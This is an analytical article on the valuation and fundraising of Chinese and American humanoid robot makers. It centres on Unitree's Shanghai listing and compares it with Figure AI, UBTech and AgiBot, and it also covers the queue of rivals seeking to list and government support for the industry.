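Figure AI, the most valuable American humanoid company, was worth $39 billion in a funding round in September 2025, according to Gordon. Unitree was worth about $45 billion on 1 December 2026. The two valuations come from different kinds of sale, so they aren't directly comparable.

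A private valuation comes from one negotiation with a few investors, who usually receive preferred shares. If the company is later sold for a low price, holders of these shares typically get their money back before founders and employees get anything. This protection makes preferred shares worth more than ordinary ones, but the headline valuation prices every share as if it were preferred. This valuation then stays the same until the next funding round, however much the market changes.

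Unitree's value changes with every trade in its ordinary shares, which carry no such protection. This valuation has a different weakness, because trading in only 7.4 percent of the company sets the price.

It is fairer to compare both companies' private valuations. In June 2025, investors valued Unitree at 12.7 billion yuan, or about $1.8 billion. Figure's funding round three months later valued it at over 20 times as much. Unitree's sales have grown quickly since, but most of the change in the companies' relative valuations reflects what investors on the Shanghai exchange are willing to pay.

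UBTech is easier to compare with Unitree because its shares also trade every day. On 5 August it was worth 19.4 times its 2025 revenue, based on figures in the 宇树科技 announcement. The forum copy of JPMorgan's note puts a target of HK$77 about 30 percent above the current price, which implies that UBTech's shares had fallen to about HK$59 by 24 November. At that price, UBTech is worth roughly 26 billion yuan, or 13 times its 2025 revenue. Unitree is worth more than 11 times as much, although its 2025 revenue was lower.

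Unitree's profits justify some of the difference, but probably not all of it. JPMorgan attributes part of Unitree's price to the scarcity of similar shares on the mainland market. That premium could shrink when similar companies list.

### The case for paying this much

Buyers can pay this much without believing that Unitree will probably succeed on the scale the price requires, because a small chance of a large enough gain can be worth a lot. A shareholder can lose no more than the purchase price, while a company that supplied much of the world's physical labor could be worth many times 302 billion yuan.

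The argument holds only if the gain is large enough for the odds. A rough test assumes that Unitree either succeeds by 2035 or turns out to be worth only 60 billion yuan in today's money, about its value at the issue price. It also assumes that investors want a return of 10 percent a year, that successful companies trade at 25 times earnings, and that there is a 15 percent tax on profit. The last column shows the share of Goldman's $138 billion market Unitree would need in 2035, at an operating margin of 25 percent.

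| Chance of success | Value needed in 2035 if it succeeds (trillion yuan) | Annual profit needed (billion yuan) | Share of Goldman's 2035 market |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.7 | 28 | 15% |
| 50% | 1.3 | 51 | 26% |
| 20% | 3.0 | 120 | 61% |
| 10% | 5.8 | 234 | 120% |

The top row gives a market share of about 15 percent, which is what Du thinks the price assumes. On these assumptions, her scenario justifies today's price only if it is certain to happen. For an investor who gives Unitree a 20 percent chance of succeeding, the success would have to be much bigger to justify the price, such as a 15 percent share of a market four times the size Goldman expects, or about 27 million robots a year at Goldman's average price.

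For the market to be that big by 2035, robots would soon have to be able to do most ordinary manual work. That is possible if general AI models keep improving quickly and the improvement carries over to handling objects. Forecasters have recently underestimated both AI progress and humanoid shipments. But a market of that size would also attract large technology companies and carmakers, making it harder for Unitree to keep its market share and its 25 percent margin. Even at a fair price, a buyer with a 20 percent chance of success would have an 80 percent chance of losing about four-fifths of the investment.

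Many buyers probably plan to sell long before 2035. On 26 October, investors traded shares equal to 38 percent of the free float, according to 国际金融报. People who hold a share for a few days only need to judge what the next buyer will pay, and Unitree's profit in 2035 hardly affects that.

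## Has the listing helped other robot makers raise money?

The listing has probably helped other robot makers raise money a little. AgiBot, Unitree's largest rival, raised several billion yuan privately in late 2026 at a valuation of more than 60 billion yuan, four times its 2025 level. But AgiBot's sales have grown almost as fast as its valuation, which was already rising before August. Several other robot makers that want to list are still waiting, and UBTech's shares have fallen since Unitree listed.

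### How one listing can affect other companies

Once a company trades on an exchange, founders of similar private companies can point to its public price and ask investors for the same multiple of revenue. In July, one Unitree investor expected a valuation of about 40 billion yuan, which China Economic Review's *Unitree Robotics wins approval for Shanghai IPO* (2026) described as a possible benchmark for other Chinese robot makers.

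The listing also shows early investors how they could cash out of a robot maker. Venture capital funds eventually have to return money to their own investors, so they prefer companies whose shares they will be able to sell. Unitree's earlier shareholders cannot sell before August 2027, so for now its example is only encouragement. HongShan, which owns shares in both Unitree and AgiBot, has made a huge gain on paper but cannot yet put that money into another robot maker.

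A large listing can also hurt rivals by taking money that investors might have put into them. Unitree raised more than twice what Deep Robotics hopes to raise. However, robot makers probably face more competition for investment from other technology companies. Gordon names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Yangtze Memory and Baidu's chip subsidiary among those considering listings, and CXMT's offering in July was far larger than Unitree's.

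### Related shares rose, but UBTech fell

On 26 May, after the Shanghai exchange announced the date of Unitree's review, investors bought shares in companies connected with robots. Yicai's *Chinese Robot Makers Soar as Unitree Closes In on USD619 Million IPO* (2026) reports these gains:

| Company | Gain on 26 May |
|---|---|
| Swancor Advanced Materials | 18% |
| Shenzhen Wote Advanced Materials | 10%, the daily limit |
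| Sunyes Manufacturing | 10%, the daily limit |
| CSB | 9.4%, after a rise of 15% earlier in the day |

The only news was a date, so investors were probably betting that the listing would draw attention to the whole industry. Swancor also had a direct link to a humanoid maker, AgiBot, which had taken control of it in 2025.

Swancor rose by its daily limit again on 23 November, along with Hanwei Electronics and Unitree. The listing is an unlikely cause because it was three months old by then. Zhang mentions the government measures of those two days and Elon Musk's prediction that Tesla's Optimus could be doing household chores within 12 to 18 months.

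Rallies like these can make it easier for a company to sell new shares, but a one-day gain is weak evidence that any company has raised more money.

UBTech is a better test of whether Unitree's listing helped other humanoid makers, because humanoids are central to its business. UBTech listed in Hong Kong in December 2023 at HK$90 a share and raised about HK$1 billion. By late November 2026 its shares traded at about HK$59, a third below the offering price. Its market value had fallen by about a third since 5 August, even though its shipments had risen sharply.

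Some investors may have sold UBTech shares to buy Unitree's, which would fit the idea that a large listing draws money away from other companies. Hong Kong's market also weakened in the autumn, so the fall in UBTech's shares doesn't prove that investors switched. Still, the high price of Unitree's shares did not lift UBTech's.

### AgiBot's valuation has grown with its sales

AgiBot's funding gives the clearest before-and-after comparison. The table sets its valuations beside Unitree's at about the same time.

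| Date | AgiBot (billion yuan) | Unitree (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 15, private valuation | 12.7, private valuation |
| July 2026 | 35 to 43, sought in a Hong Kong listing | about 40, expected in its offering |
| Mid-October 2026 | about 50, planned private round | 163, lowest market value |
| Early December 2026 | over 60, completed private round | about 302, market value |

Gasgoo's *AgiBot Launches Hong Kong IPO Process* (2026) gives the July valuation range for AgiBot. The range was a target, and nobody had yet paid that price, but it shows that investors were discussing more than twice the 2025 valuation before Unitree's shares had traded.

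AgiBot's growth can explain nearly all of the increase:

- In 2025: a valuation of 15 billion yuan ÷ revenue of 1.05 billion = about 14.
- In December 2026: 60 billion ÷ 4 billion (twice its first-half revenue) = about 15.

So private investors are paying about the same for each yuan of AgiBot's sales as they did in 2025. If the listing had made them willing to pay much more, this ratio should have risen. The listing could still have helped keep it steady, because investors often pay a lower multiple as a company gets bigger.

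Unitree's market value on 1 December was 131 times its annual revenue, again estimated by doubling the first-half figure. At that ratio, AgiBot would be worth about 524 billion yuan. Unitree's published profits and tradable shares justify a higher ratio than AgiBot's, but hardly one nine times as high. AgiBot's new valuation is much closer to the 61 billion yuan valuation at which Unitree sold its shares in August. Professional investors seem to treat Unitree's issue price as a more useful guide than its price on the exchange.

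### Has private funding cooled?

In early October, 曹 (2026) wrote in *刚扭亏就变脸，“杭州六小龙”云深处“带伤”IPO* that investors had begun to judge Hangzhou's technology start-ups more soberly after steep falls in the shares of Unitree and the software company Manycore. Unitree's shares reached their lowest point five days later.

AgiBot's latest round is evidence against a general funding freeze. In mid-October the company was seeking 1 to 1.5 billion yuan at a valuation of about 50 billion, according to TechNode's *Robot maker AGIBOT nears new funding round at RMB 50 billion valuation* (2026). By 2 December it had raised several billion yuan at a valuation of more than 60 billion. Unitree's share price had recovered strongly in the meantime, which may have helped AgiBot, but optimism about AI could have raised both companies' valuations.

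The investors in AGIBOT's round included the National AI Fund, the conglomerates Fosun and CP Group, and companies in medical devices, electronics and car sales, according to Gasgoo's *AGIBOT Completes New Funding Round Worth Billions of Yuan* (2026). Tianyi Capital, a strategic investor in Unitree's offering, also invested.

One successful round is weak evidence about smaller companies, which may find it harder to raise money if investors concentrate on the leaders. AgiBot's robot rental subsidiary, Qingtianzu, announced a round of several hundred million yuan on 13 November, but it benefits from its parent's reputation. Noetix, an independent maker of cheap humanoids, raised about 1 billion yuan in March, five months before Unitree listed. State-backed funds also make the listing's effect harder to judge, because they may invest to support the industry when private investors would hold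 back.

### The queue to list began before August

By mid-June, 46 robot-related companies were waiting to list in Hong Kong, according to 证券日报's *机器人企业上市热 创新生态加速形成* (2026). Unitree's first day of trading can't have caused that queue, though its application in March may have encouraged some of them. The table shows the progress of several robot makers.

| Company | Exchange | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
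| SEER Robotics | Hong Kong | | Listed on 24 June |
| ROKAE | Hong Kong | up to HK$1.006 billion | Listed on 9 July |
| Deep Robotics | STAR Market | 2.5 billion yuan sought | Under questioning in early October |
| Leju | ChiNext, Shenzhen | | Under questioning in June |
| EngineAI | Hong Kong | | Filed confidentially by June |
| Noetix | Hong Kong | several hundred million dollars possible | Filed confidentially by October |
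| AgiBot | Hong Kong | | Preparing since July |

The two companies that had already listed, SEER and ROKAE, sell mainly to industry. SEER makes robot control systems, and ROKAE makes robot arms and other industrial machines. ROKAE sold its shares at HK$38, and they rose at most 8.7 percent in early trading on the first day, according to the company's listing announcement (2026). That valued ROKAE at about 18 times its 2025 revenue, half Unitree's ratio at the issue price. Dobot, already listed in Hong Kong, has applied to list on the mainland too, which suggests it expects mainland investors to pay more.

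**Deep Robotics** is the closest comparison with Unitree, because it is also from Hangzhou, makes quadrupeds and applied to the STAR Market. It plans to raise 2.5 billion yuan by selling at least 18 percent of its shares, which implies a value of about 13.9 billion yuan, or 41 times its 2025 revenue. Its 11 earlier funding rounds raised just over 1.5 billion yuan in total.

Deep Robotics' results have since weakened. It made its first annual profit in 2025, 28.7 million yuan, but lost 8.8 million in the first half of 2026. Revenue in that half reached 259 million yuan, nearly four-fifths of the total for 2025, but gross margin fell from 52.8 to 45.3 percent as customers bought large numbers of cheaper models. 曹 reports that the company's largest customer is also developing competing robots. These problems would make investors cautious however Unitree's shares performed.

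**Leju** applied in May to list on ChiNext, Shenzhen's market for growing companies, under a standard that no company had used there before. It lost money in 2025 on revenue of 258 million yuan. In June an industry association picked it for an on-site inspection, where inspectors check the company's records and its bankers' work, according to 中金在线's *机器人上市提速 乐聚仍待盈利拐点* (2026). Companies can pass such an inspection, but it usually makes the listing process longer.

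AgiBot may have to delay its listing because of its latest private funding round. It had hired CITIC, CICC and Morgan Stanley to manage the listing, according to *Chinese robot maker AgiBot targets a listing in Hong Kong’s booming market* (Chan, 2026), and some expected it to list as early as August. Hong Kong's rules generally require 120 days between the end of a late private round and the first day of trading. If the latest round closed around the start of December, AgiBot could not list until about the end of March 2027 without an exemption.

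Selling shares in Hong Kong has also become harder. In November a drug company, 和美药业, postponed its listing and returned applicants' money, although four fund managers had already agreed to invest. 融中财经's *港股IPO大撤单* (2026) describes it as one of several companies that stopped shortly before listing. AgiBot, EngineAI and Noetix may therefore face a weaker market than they first expected. Mainland regulators have also slowed listings by humanoid robot makers.

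### What the state has done

The Chinese government supports the whole industry. In 2023 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published a plan for humanoid robots that called for mass production and two or three globally influential companies by 2025, and a secure supply chain by 2027. Government bodies have since also provided money and orders. State-backed funds own shares in both Unitree and AgiBot, and local governments pay for much of the data collection. The elderly-care plan of 23 November encourages nursing homes and community services to use service robots and exoskeletons.

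The broader market measures announced a day before that plan benefited robot makers along with everyone else. Regulators cut the deposit for buying shares with borrowed money from 100 to 80 percent and reduced exchange fees.

It is less clear whether officials favored Unitree's listing in particular. The best evidence that they did is the speed of the exchange's review, which took 73 days. Deep Robotics was still answering questions after 139 days (王, 2026, *云深处、博睿康等企业回复问询*). Wang Xingxing's meeting with President Xi and Unitree's appearances on national television also make political favor plausible.

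But Deep Robotics caused some of the delay itself. It took 81 days to submit its first set of answers, 411 pages on 15 questions, which is longer than Unitree's whole review took. Unitree was also a stronger candidate, with large profits and customers who pay promptly, so its review could have been fast without an order from senior officials. Officials probably welcomed the listing and may have given it priority, but this is an inference.

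Official support didn't get Unitree the best price either, because regulators prefer low issue prices. A higher price would have given its rivals a more favorable benchmark for their own offerings.

### How American robot makers raise money

The leading American humanoid makers rely on private investors, as Figure AI does, or on another business, as with Tesla, which can pay for Optimus with money from its cars and other products. Neither company needs to list a humanoid business to keep going, so Unitree's success in Shanghai matters less to them than to Chinese start-ups.

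Figure's $39 billion valuation is more than a year old but still over four times AgiBot's $9 billion. American investors are paying for the chance that Figure will develop the better task model, and the US ban on new foreign-made robots may also add to Figure's value. Current sales explain little of the difference, since Chinese companies made almost all of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026.
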